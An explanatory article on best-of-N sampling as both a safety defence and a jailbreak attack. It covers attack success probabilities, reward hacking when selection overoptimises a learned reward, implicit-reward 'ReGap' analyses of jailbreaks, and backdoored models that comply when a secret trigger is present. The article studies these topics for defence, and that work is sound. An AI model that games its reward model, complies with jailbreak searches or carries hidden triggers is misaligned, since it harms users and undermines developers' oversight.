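# Best-of-N sampling with reward models as an attack on, and a defence of, language model safety

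## Sampling, scoring and the two uses of best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's output without changing the model. A program draws N responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Developers first used it to make answers more helpful, and it can also make them safer if the score reflects safety. Someone who wants a harmful response from a model that nearly always refuses can also keep trying and use the one attempt that succeeds. Both uses depend on the model's answers varying from one attempt to the next.

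### Why one prompt gets many answers

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next token. Because each token depends on the ones before it, two runs that draw different tokens early on can produce very different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

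In practice, a model's output at temperature 0 often varies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding produces very slightly different sums. After the engineers rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

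Safety training changes these probabilities. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers turn human judgements of responses into a numerical reward and adjust the model so that high-reward responses, including refusals of harmful requests, become more likely. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) writes the objective as the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving too far from the model's starting distribution. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to an objective of this form, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. That factor can be tiny but is never zero. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution still gives reason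 to expect that a harmful response the original model could produce stays possible after training. The practical risk depends on how rare that response has become.

Small models sometimes respond inconsistently to the same harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each with different random seeds and temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Across five runs at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. However, much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, and labels for the few self-harm requests hardly varied, so the overall range is a poor guide to the most dangerous requests.

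### Reward models, filters and judges

Best-of-N needs something to produce the scores. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have converted to output a single number in place of text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs at OpenAI out of comparisons. They showed people a Reddit post with two candidate summaries, asked which was better, collected about 65,000 such choices and trained the model to predict them. For a post x with preferred summary y₁ and rejected summary y₀, training minimises

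−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ),

where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above the other one.

That formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning, and adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a reward model the same way for a question-answering system. On its scale, a lead of 1 point corresponds to a prediction that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training comparisons, it agreed with the human labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other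 (66.9%). That is a respectable result for the model, but the labellers disagreed often enough that their preferences are an imprecise target.

A safety filter is a classifier that accepts or rejects each response on safety grounds, without ranking the ones it accepts. Constrained best-of-N combines such a filter with a reward model. In the typical pipeline that *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes, the system samples several responses, discards those the filter rejects and ranks the rest with the reward model.

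A judge may be the same sort of classifier, but it is used in an evaluation to decide afterwards whether a response was harmful, and therefore whether an attack counts as a success. The attack here is a jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained model give a response that its training should have suppressed. Judges can be models, people or a mixture. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade each response, then reviewed by hand everything it flagged as a possible jailbreak. They had reason to be careful, because judges disagree. Larsen had two judge models apply the same rubric to one small model's responses, and found unstable labels on 32% of requests with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

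### Where best-of-N came from

Let y₁, …, y_N be responses to a prompt x, drawn independently from the reference policy (the unmodified model, or its probability distribution over outputs). Best-of-N returns whichever yᵢ has the largest r(x, yᵢ). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) credits this procedure to Stiennon and colleagues, whose main method was reinforcement learning. They describe best-of-N in an appendix as a simple but inefficient way to test scoring metrics. They used a metric to choose the best of up to 2,048 summaries, then asked people to judge the quality of the chosen summary. They tested their reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by the reward models. They also found that optimising too hard against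 an early reward model made the summaries worse. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

A year later best-of-N had become the main method. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to imitate people searching the web and writing answers with references. Their system then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question, depending on the size of the model, and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the plain model's answers 68% of the time. For reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, one of which is that 64 attempts can visit many more websites than a single attempt, and the reward model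 can compare the results afterwards. The method needs more computation, since the system writes 64 answers for every one that a user reads.

Jinnai and colleagues explain that best-of-N has stayed popular because it doesn't require retraining the language model, which is the most expensive step. When human preferences change, updating the reward model is enough. Best-of-N also needs only the language model's finished outputs, so it works on models whose internals are inaccessible.

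An attacker also has access only to outputs. In 2024, Hughes et al. and Beetham et al. independently used best-of-N sampling to attack safety training.

### Who samples, what varies and which score decides

Hughes and colleagues submit a harmful request in many slightly altered forms until one gets a harmful response. Beetham and colleagues have a second language model write different additions to the request, and score each with an "unsafe" reward that favours additions likely to make the target model comply. They treat the attack as an alignment problem with the reward reversed. An even simpler attack is to resend the same prompt and rely on randomness in the model's output to produce a harmful response.

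| | Defender choosing among responses | Attacker choosing among prompts | Attacker resending one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who samples | The developer or operator | The attacker | The attacker |
| What varies | The response | The prompt, and usually the response with it | The response |
| What decides | A reward model, sometimes after a safety filter | A judge, an "unsafe" reward or the attacker's own reading | A judge or the attacker's own reading |
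| When sampling stops | After all N candidates | Usually at the first success, otherwise at N | Usually at the first success, otherwise at N |

A defender choosing among responses and an attacker resending a prompt draw from the same distribution and differ only in which responses they keep. Varying the prompt is a separate operation, which some papers count separately. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses N for the number of altered prompts and M for the number of responses drawn for each, so an attack can have N = 1 (pure resending), M = 1 (a new prompt every time) or anything in between. The distinction matters in practice because Hughes and colleagues found that altered prompts succeeded considerably more often than plain resends.

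According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), N attempts are meaningful only if they differ, and the difference has to come from randomness in the prompt or in the system under attack. Sending one prompt 1,000 times to a model that always returns the same words amounts to one attempt.

Attack and defence also differ in when sampling can stop. An attacker usually needs only one success, not the most harmful of N responses, so the judge acts as a reward with a threshold. A response above the threshold scores 1, any other response scores 0, and the attacker stops at the first 1. The maximum of N such scores is 1 exactly when at least one attempt succeeds, so stopping early saves attempts without changing the chance of success. A defender who wants the highest-scoring of N responses under an ordinary reward model has to draw all N, because any later candidate might score higher.

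### The same formula, twice

Call p the per-attempt success probability, the chance that a single attempt on a given request gets a harmful response. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response on each attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same 1% chance and calculates a success rate of about 1% for one attempt, 60% for 90 and 98% for 400. The success rate rises only because the attacker makes more attempts, as the chance on each attempt stays the same. An attacker who stops at the first success, with a cap of 100, makes about 63 attempts on average. Evaluations usually report the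 attack success rate at N (ASR@N), which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

For the defender, call u the probability that a single response to some prompt is unsafe, and imagine a perfect scorer, one that ranks every safe response above every unsafe one. Best-of-N then returns something unsafe only when all N candidates are unsafe:

P(unsafe output) = u^N.

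Even if a jailbreak has pushed u to 90%, the best of 16 responses is unsafe only 18.5% of the time, and the best of 64 only 0.12%. The defender succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = 1 − u is the chance that a response is safe. The same formula, with s replaced by the chance of a harmful response, gives the attacker's probability of finding a rare one among refusals.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) argues that one may care about how consistently an attack works, and counts a request as broken only if all N attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, this happens with probability p^N, which is also the failure rate of a defender with a perfect scorer.

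Suppose p, the probability that a single response is harmful, is 0.01, and the operator draws two responses to every prompt and returns the safer one. An attempt then succeeds only if both responses are harmful, which has probability 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 63% to about 1%. The defender gains this advantage with only one extra response per prompt, but the calculation assumes independent attempts, the same p for every request and a perfect scorer.

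Independence is probably the least troublesome of these when an attacker simply resends the same prompt, because each response is a fresh draw from the same distribution. It fails when the attacker uses the result of one attempt to design the next, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that such adaptive attacks may not follow the formula.

The single fixed p is a worse assumption, because Larsen's models complied with some requests only some of the time and refused others every time. *The Great Pretender* gives each request its own hidden p, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) draws those values from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0, for example, the average is still 0.01, but 100 attempts break 43% of the requests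 instead of the 63% for a shared p, and no number of attempts will break more than half.

Variation between requests hurts the defender too, and more severely. Suppose half of all jailbreak prompts produce an unsafe response every time and the other half do so 80% of the time. The average is 90%, as before. But the scorer can't select a safe response if the model never produces one, so best-of-64 returns an unsafe response about half the time, compared with 0.12% when every prompt had the same 90% rate.

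No learned scorer is perfect. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if an attacker's judge wrongly flags harmless responses at a rate f, it will report at least one false success in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the measured attack success rate would be 63% even if the model never gave a harmful answer. When best-of-N is used as a defence, a safety filter lets some unsafe responses through. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* describes how the reward model can then give one of them a high score, and best-of-N may return it to the user.

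## What selection by reward does to a model's outputs

A yes-or-no verdict on each response was enough to calculate an attacker's chance of success. But reward models give a range of scores, and choosing the highest-scoring response changes the probability of every response, even where the responses differ in ways unrelated to safety. A short calculation gives the exact change for a single prompt.

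### How selection changes the probabilities

Suppose that all possible responses to the prompt have different scores. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the reference policy scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns something that scores no higher than y only if all N candidates do, which has probability F(y)^N. The probability that it returns y itself is therefore

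π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and discusses a toy model with three possible responses, which have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. By the formula, best-of-4 returns the worst response 0.8% of the time, the middle one 65% and the best one 34%. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same whether the best response scored slightly higher than the others or much higher.

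One measure of the improvement is the win rate, the chance that the selected response outscores a fresh random response from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. The N candidates and this opponent are all drawn from the reference policy, so without ties each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(N+1), and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1).

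KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old probability. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Developers usually want a small KL divergence, because a model that stays close to the reference policy should keep most of its abilities.

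If scores are continuous, each one can be replaced by its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. The percentile of a random response is uniformly distributed, while the highest of N percentiles has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density. Since log u averages −1/N, this comes to

log N − (N−1)/N.

| N | Win rate, N/(N+1) | KL divergence, log N − (N−1)/N |
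|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 nats |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 nats |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound, and that N/(N+1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Both are nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the N candidates almost never repeat. With two equally likely responses, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large N is. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because half the time the opponent also gives the better response and ties, which counts as half a win. In their tests on a 9-billion-parameter model, the KL formula was already far too high at N = 20 for questions with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France.

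These win rates also assume that the reward model's scores are correct. Human judges preferred Nakano and colleagues' best-of-64 answers 68% of the time, well below the 98.5% in the table. Disagreement among people explains some of the difference, but errors in the reward model could explain much of it too.

### The trade-off between reward and divergence

RLHF makes a similar trade-off explicitly. Write π₀ for the reference policy. The training objective is to find the distribution π that maximises

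E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The solution is the reweighting by exp(reward/β) from earlier, which is called the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the rescaling constant. A large β keeps π* close to the reference policy, and a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses. Each β gives the highest average reward that any distribution can reach at that KL divergence, so together the tilted distributions trace out a frontier.

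Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much reward the frontier offers. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Average this once over π* and once over π₀, subtract, and Z cancels:

E_π*[r] − E_π₀[r] = β·[ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) ].

They also show how to estimate this gain from the reference policy's own responses, before any training. About 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough.

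They then compared real methods with the frontier on summarising Reddit posts and on responding safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful text. For the safety task they used a 7-billion-parameter model and a reward model trained on safety preferences. Best-of-N lay on or near the frontier for every N they tried, from 1 to 10,000. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained only a fraction as much reward at the same KL divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. This is strong evidence that best-of-N is an efficient way to raise a given score, but they measured success with the same score they were optimising.

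Best-of-N doesn't always come close to the frontier. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example of three responses with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the middle response to 50% and the best one to 19%, for an average score of 0.24 and a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence leaves the middle response at about 19% and raises the best one to 34%, for an average score of 0.32. Much of best-of-N's divergence comes from favouring a mediocre response, because the selection doesn't take into account how little that response improves on the worst one. In this example, best-of-N gets close to the frontier only at about N = 50.

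### Why theorists disagree about whether best-of-N is optimal

When the learned reward r differs from the true reward r*, how well best-of-N performs depends on how one measures success. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the average true reward, and measures the reward model's error by ε², the mean squared difference between r and r* over the reference policy's responses.

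The damage that such an error can do depends on coverage, which compares the reference policy with some better policy π⁺:

C = E_π⁺[ π⁺(y) / π₀(y) ].

If π⁺ always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has some case in which its true reward is at least ¼·√(C·ε²) below that of π⁺. With C = 100 and a mean squared error ε² of 0.0016, the loss is at least 0.1. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N can match the best possible guarantee if no response is too many times more likely under π⁺ than under the reference policy. If only the average of this ratio, C, is limited, best-of-N falls short of that guarantee. It also gets worse once N is too large.

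Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, and that the reward model scores all the others correctly. The reward model's mean squared error is tiny, but best-of-N returns a worthless response with probability 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1.6% at N = 16 and 63% at N = 1,000. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of finding a rare harmful response, except that here the operator's own search finds the reward model's mistake.

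Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They point out that developers rarely observe a true numerical reward and mostly have comparisons between responses. They therefore measure success by the win rate under r*, and the reward model's error ε by how often r and r* disagree about which of two random responses is better. Leaving out constants, best-of-N falls short of π⁺ by at most

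N·ε·log(1/ε) + E_M(π⁺ ‖ π₀), with M = N/log(1/ε).

The first term grows with N, since a larger search is more likely to find the reward model's mistakes. The second term shrinks with N. It measures how much of π⁺ consists of responses that are more than M times as likely under π⁺ as under the reference policy, which a small sample will probably miss. They also prove that best-of-N with the right N has the best guarantee of any selection method, up to a logarithmic factor.

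The two results are compatible because missing a few rare responses can lower the average reward sharply while barely changing the win rate. In the cases where best-of-N performs badly in Huang and colleagues' analysis, those rare responses have a very high true reward, so they raise the average a lot. The win rate ignores the size of the margin, so a response that beats 99% of the alternatives has the same win rate whether it wins by a little or a lot.

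For safety, this insensitivity is a drawback. If 1% of a system's outputs become catastrophic, its win rate falls by at most 1 percentage point, no matter how much harm they do. The average true reward is probably the better measure when some harmful responses are much worse than others. If every response is simply safe or unsafe, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by both. Sriraman and Block also observe that well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed Huang and colleagues' more complex alternative in practice, either giving better responses or needing fewer samples. However, choosing N well requires some information about the true reward, which the operator lacks.

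### When more selection makes responses worse

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give reward hacking a formal definition. Take a selection method with a setting θ, such as N, where raising θ raises both the average learned reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy. Hacking occurs if there is a threshold θ† such that

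E_θ[r*] < E_θ†[r*] for every θ > θ†.

Beyond that threshold, the true reward stays below the level it had reached. This has been compared to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

In one experiment, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 60,000 generated responses to a single Reddit post. A true reward was then constructed to agree with the learned one except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the learned reward rose. In one version, the disagreement covered only the top 5%. A random response has a 5% chance of falling in this region, but best-of-N picks from it 56% of the time at N = 16 and 92% at N = 50. The true reward rose with N at first, then fell. From about N = 50, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

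The experiment shows how much damage a small region of error can do, but not how common such regions are, because the researchers introduced the error themselves. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern without introducing any error. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, best-of-N first improved a model's accuracy and then reduced it, while the learned reward kept rising.

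Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as N grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. An operator could then find the best N by increasing it until quality began to fall, but the claim seems too strong as stated. Suppose the bottom 90% of responses by learned score are bad, the next 9% are good, the next 0.99% are bad and the top 0.01% are good. Best-of-N then returns a good response 9% of the time at N = 1, 71% at N = 25, about 10% at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when the reward model gets steadily less reliable towards the top of its range.

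The reward model's errors also matter more as optimisation gets stronger. In the tilted distribution, overrating a response by 1 point multiplies its weight by exp(1/β) relative to a correctly scored response, which is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add that training on comparisons doesn't directly limit these errors, because comparisons record which response people preferred but not by how much.

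Some of the errors concern format. If the answers people preferred in the training comparisons tended to be longer or have more bulleted lists, a reward model may learn to add points for length or bullets regardless of content. Suppose a tenth of a model's responses are bulleted lists, no better than the rest, and scores follow a normal distribution except for a bonus of one standard deviation for bullets. About a third of best-of-16 outputs will then be bulleted lists, and part of the increase in the average reward score will come from layout alone.

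Averaging several reward models reduces some errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the loss from using learned rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Averaging doesn't remove biases that all the models share, such as a bonus for bulleted lists, and the researchers leave these systematic biases to future work.

### Softer selection and the option to refuse every candidate

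Soft best-of-N samples N responses but doesn't always pick the one with the highest reward. It picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. With β = 0.1, for example, responses that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have chances of about 73%, 27% and 0.07%. The method approaches ordinary best-of-N as β approaches 0, and as β grows it approaches a uniformly random choice among the responses, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy.

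For a fixed β, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. At β = 0.5 and N = 16, this bound is 0.09 nats. At β = 0.1, the numerator is about 5,500, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless N is in the thousands. Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant with a single parameter, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many candidates. When the scores are percentiles, the variant's KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

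Both methods limit how far the operator relies on the reward model but don't correct it, and someone still has to choose the limit. Khalaf and colleagues choose it using a calibration set with both learned and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. For soft best-of-N, the best setting is the one at which the learned score no longer correlates with the true reward among the selected responses. In some of their runs, the reward model was so poor that the best choice was not to select at all.

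Sriraman and Block suggest a simpler rule. The operator chooses a number M, draws N responses, and returns one at random from the top N/M by score. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the operator picks at random from the top 100. However large N gets, the rule makes no response much more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so it favours responses that the model would give fairly often anyway. In the example with 1 worthless response in 1,000, this rule returns a worthless one about 1.6% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary best-of-1,600. More samples no longer make the result worse, but the operator has to tune M instead of N. Jinnai and colleagues also favour typical responses, by adding a bonus to each candidate's score for resembling the other candidates. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampling method has a similar aim.

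All of these methods return a response even when every candidate is bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) changes the training data so that the system can decline. Labellers see several responses and may reject them all. The reward model learns from these choices to score a response below zero when people would rather have no response, so its scores show whether a response is acceptable as well as how it compares with the others.

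A fixed cutoff at zero isn't enough, because more candidates give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. If 98% of the responses to a hard prompt score below zero, the best of 32 will still score above zero 48% of the time. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as N grows. They collect scores for prompts on which fewer than about 5% of responses seem acceptable, let G(τ) be the share of those scores at or below τ, and choose the threshold τ_N so that

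G(τ_N)^N = G(0).

The best of N candidates is then no more likely to pass its threshold than a single response is to pass a threshold of zero. The system draws candidates in batches and stops as soon as the best so far passes the threshold for the number drawn. If none passes, the system can decline to answer or refer the request to a person.

Rho and Lee tested the method on a small model that writes positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. With ordinary best-of-N and a cutoff at zero, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as acceptable rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though average quality improved. Two batches of 16 with the higher thresholds cut the number to 63, and the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The exact counts are doubtful, since 210 mistakes at the reported precision of 88% would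 imply 1,750 accepted responses from a test set of 1,000 prompts. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the task is very different from deciding whether a response is dangerous.

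## What a reward gap measures

The selection methods described so far require running a reward model. Researchers who study why jailbreaks work rarely have the developer's reward model, so they infer rewards from the probabilities that the trained model assigns to its responses. Papers in this area use "gap" for several quantities, which are easy to confuse because they all compare a safety-trained model with another model.

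### Three quantities on one small example

Suppose a harmful request has only two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer. The base model, which has had no safety training, refuses 20% of the time. Safety training gives the refusal a reward of 3 and the harmful answer a reward of −3, with β = 1. If training reaches the tilted distribution exactly, the aligned model gives the harmful answer 0.98% of the time.

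| | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward | 3 | −3 |
| Probability under the base model | 20% | 80% |
| Probability under the aligned model | 99.02% | 0.98% |
| Implicit reward | 1.60 | −4.40 |

The implicit reward of a response is its log-probability under the aligned model π minus its log-probability under the base model π₀. It is positive if training made the response more likely. The formula for the tilted distribution implies that the actual reward is β times the implicit reward plus β·log Z. Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can therefore recover the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. In the example, log Z is 1.40, and each implicit reward is 1.40 below the actual one. The constant cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) points out. Some papers, including *On the Limited Generalization Capability of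 the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), keep β in the definition and others drop it, so their numbers can be on different scales.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, define ReGap as the implicit reward of a harmless response y⁺ minus the implicit reward of a harmful response y⁻ to the same prompt:

ReGap = log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ).

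The constant cancels, and the example gives 1.60 + 4.40 = 6, exactly the difference between the two safety rewards. ReGap can also be read as how far training moved the odds of refusing. Those odds were 1 to 4 in the base model and are about 101 to 1 in the aligned model, an increase by a factor of e⁶, or about 403.

The "safety net" of Beetham and colleagues compares whole policies instead of single responses. It needs an unsafe reward, which here can be the safety reward with its sign reversed. Let π_unsafe be the policy that maximises this reward, with the usual KL penalty, starting from the base model. Let π_algo be the policy that does the same starting from the aligned model. The safety net is the average unsafe reward under π_unsafe minus the average under π_algo. In the example, π_unsafe gives the harmful answer 99.94% of the time, for an average of 3.00, and π_algo gives it 80% of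 the time, for an average of 1.80, so the safety net is 1.20.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse another gap, which is the true reward a developer loses by aligning a model to a learned reward instead of the true one. Unlike the other three quantities, this gap cannot be computed without the true reward.

### The implicit reward records a change

A positive ReGap means that training moved the model towards the harmless response, which may still be unlikely. If training had moved the odds in the example by only 1 nat, ReGap would be positive and the aligned model would still give the harmful answer 60% of the time. Conversely, a model that nearly always refuses can have a negative ReGap. If a base model refused a request 99.9% of the time and its aligned version 99% of the time, ReGap would be −2.3.

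Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a 1-billion-parameter model so that its implicit reward would distinguish correct from incorrect answers to a graph problem. The task was to find a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked the correct answer higher 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route. Training had raised the probability of correct answers relative to its starting value, which was close to zero.

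The implicit reward also depends heavily on wording. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same data, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit ones were usually less accurate when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but did as well or better when the test moved from general chat to maths and code. Their analysis shows that raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it, which explains the weakness with paraphrases. A ReGap calculated from one refusal and one harmful answer therefore depends partly on how those two texts are worded, and averaging over several versions of each would be more reliable.

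On ordinary prompts, though, the implicit reward does seem to be higher for safer responses. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared aligned and base models from four open families on harmful queries from a human-preference dataset. In all four families, the responses people had preferred tended to score higher than those they had rejected, at least in the lowest 15% of scores, the range the researchers plotted. They also warn that an implicit safety reward can be reversed at sampling time to favour harmful responses.

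### The claim that jailbreaks exploit misspecified rewards

Xie and colleagues use ReGap to argue that reward misspecification is the primary cause of jailbreaks. A reward is misspecified at a prompt if a worse response gets a higher score than a better one.

1. Any fine-tuned model is the optimal solution of the RLHF objective for its own implicit reward.
2. The rewards used in alignment are often wrong, because human preference data contain errors and because reward models generalise poorly to prompts unlike those in training.
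3. At some prompts, therefore, the implicit reward of the harmful response is higher than that of the harmless one, and ReGap is negative.
4. Those are the prompts at which the model gives harmful answers, so jailbreaking amounts to searching for them.

The first step is true of any two models that give every response some probability, including a model whose training went badly. It is therefore not evidence about the reward the developer actually used. The second step is well supported. Xie and colleagues cite accuracies below 80% for reward models on responses that differ only subtly.

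The problem is in the third step, which moves from errors in the developer's reward to errors in the implicit one. A negative ReGap at an unusual prompt may mean that the developer's reward model preferred the harmful answer, as the argument requires. But the reward model may also have scored both responses correctly, while the language model generalised badly because training never included a prompt of that kind. Scoring the two responses with the original reward model would distinguish these cases, but Xie and colleagues used implicit rewards because that model is usually unavailable.

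Their choice of base model adds to the doubt, because they used Llama-2-7B for every target, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned from a different model. The number the formula gives for Mistral is therefore not the implicit reward of Mistral's own training. Yet prompts chosen to lower that number jailbroke Mistral more often than any other target in their main comparison, so ReGap's usefulness there can't come from recovering the reward used to align the model.

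For the fourth step, Xie and colleagues took prompts that two automated attack systems had produced against the chat model Vicuna-13B and checked which of them worked. Prompts with a negative ReGap almost always worked. ReGap ranked the prompts with an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen successful prompt ranked above a randomly chosen failed one 97% of the time. The usual measure, which is based only on the probability of a particular harmful response, had an AUROC of 0.82.

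This is a real improvement in prediction, but some of it follows from how ReGap and attack success were defined. The harmless response in ReGap was the target's own response to the original request, normally a refusal, so ReGap falls whenever that refusal becomes unlikely. The evaluation counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. ReGap and the evaluation therefore both largely measure whether the model has stopped refusing.

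A negative ReGap also isn't necessary for a jailbreak. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ReGap stayed positive for every test prompt, yet 4.8% of the attacks were counted as successful on the first attempt and 10.6% within ten. The phrase list may have counted some of these wrongly. If even a few are real, the model can give harmful answers to prompts where its implicit reward still ranks the responses correctly, as in the example where training moved the odds by only 1 nat.

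### The backdoor test

Xie and colleagues also tested ReGap on five backdoored models, which other researchers had trained from Llama-2-7B on deliberately poisoned human feedback. Each model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the prompt ends with that model's secret trigger. Xie and colleagues measured the misspecification rate, the share of prompts with a negative ReGap.

| What follows the request | Misspecification rate |
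|---|---|
| Nothing | about 20% |
| A trigger belonging to another of the models | about 40% |
| The model's own trigger | nearly 99% |

Much of this contrast comes from how the responses were chosen. For each request, the harmless response was sampled from the poisoned model without the trigger, and the harmful response was sampled from the same model with the trigger. The implicit reward of that harmful response was then calculated with the trigger present. The average implicit reward of a model's own samples, at the prompt that produced them, is the KL divergence between the model and its base, which is never negative. The harmful response therefore has a built-in advantage when the trigger is present, as does the harmless response when it is absent.

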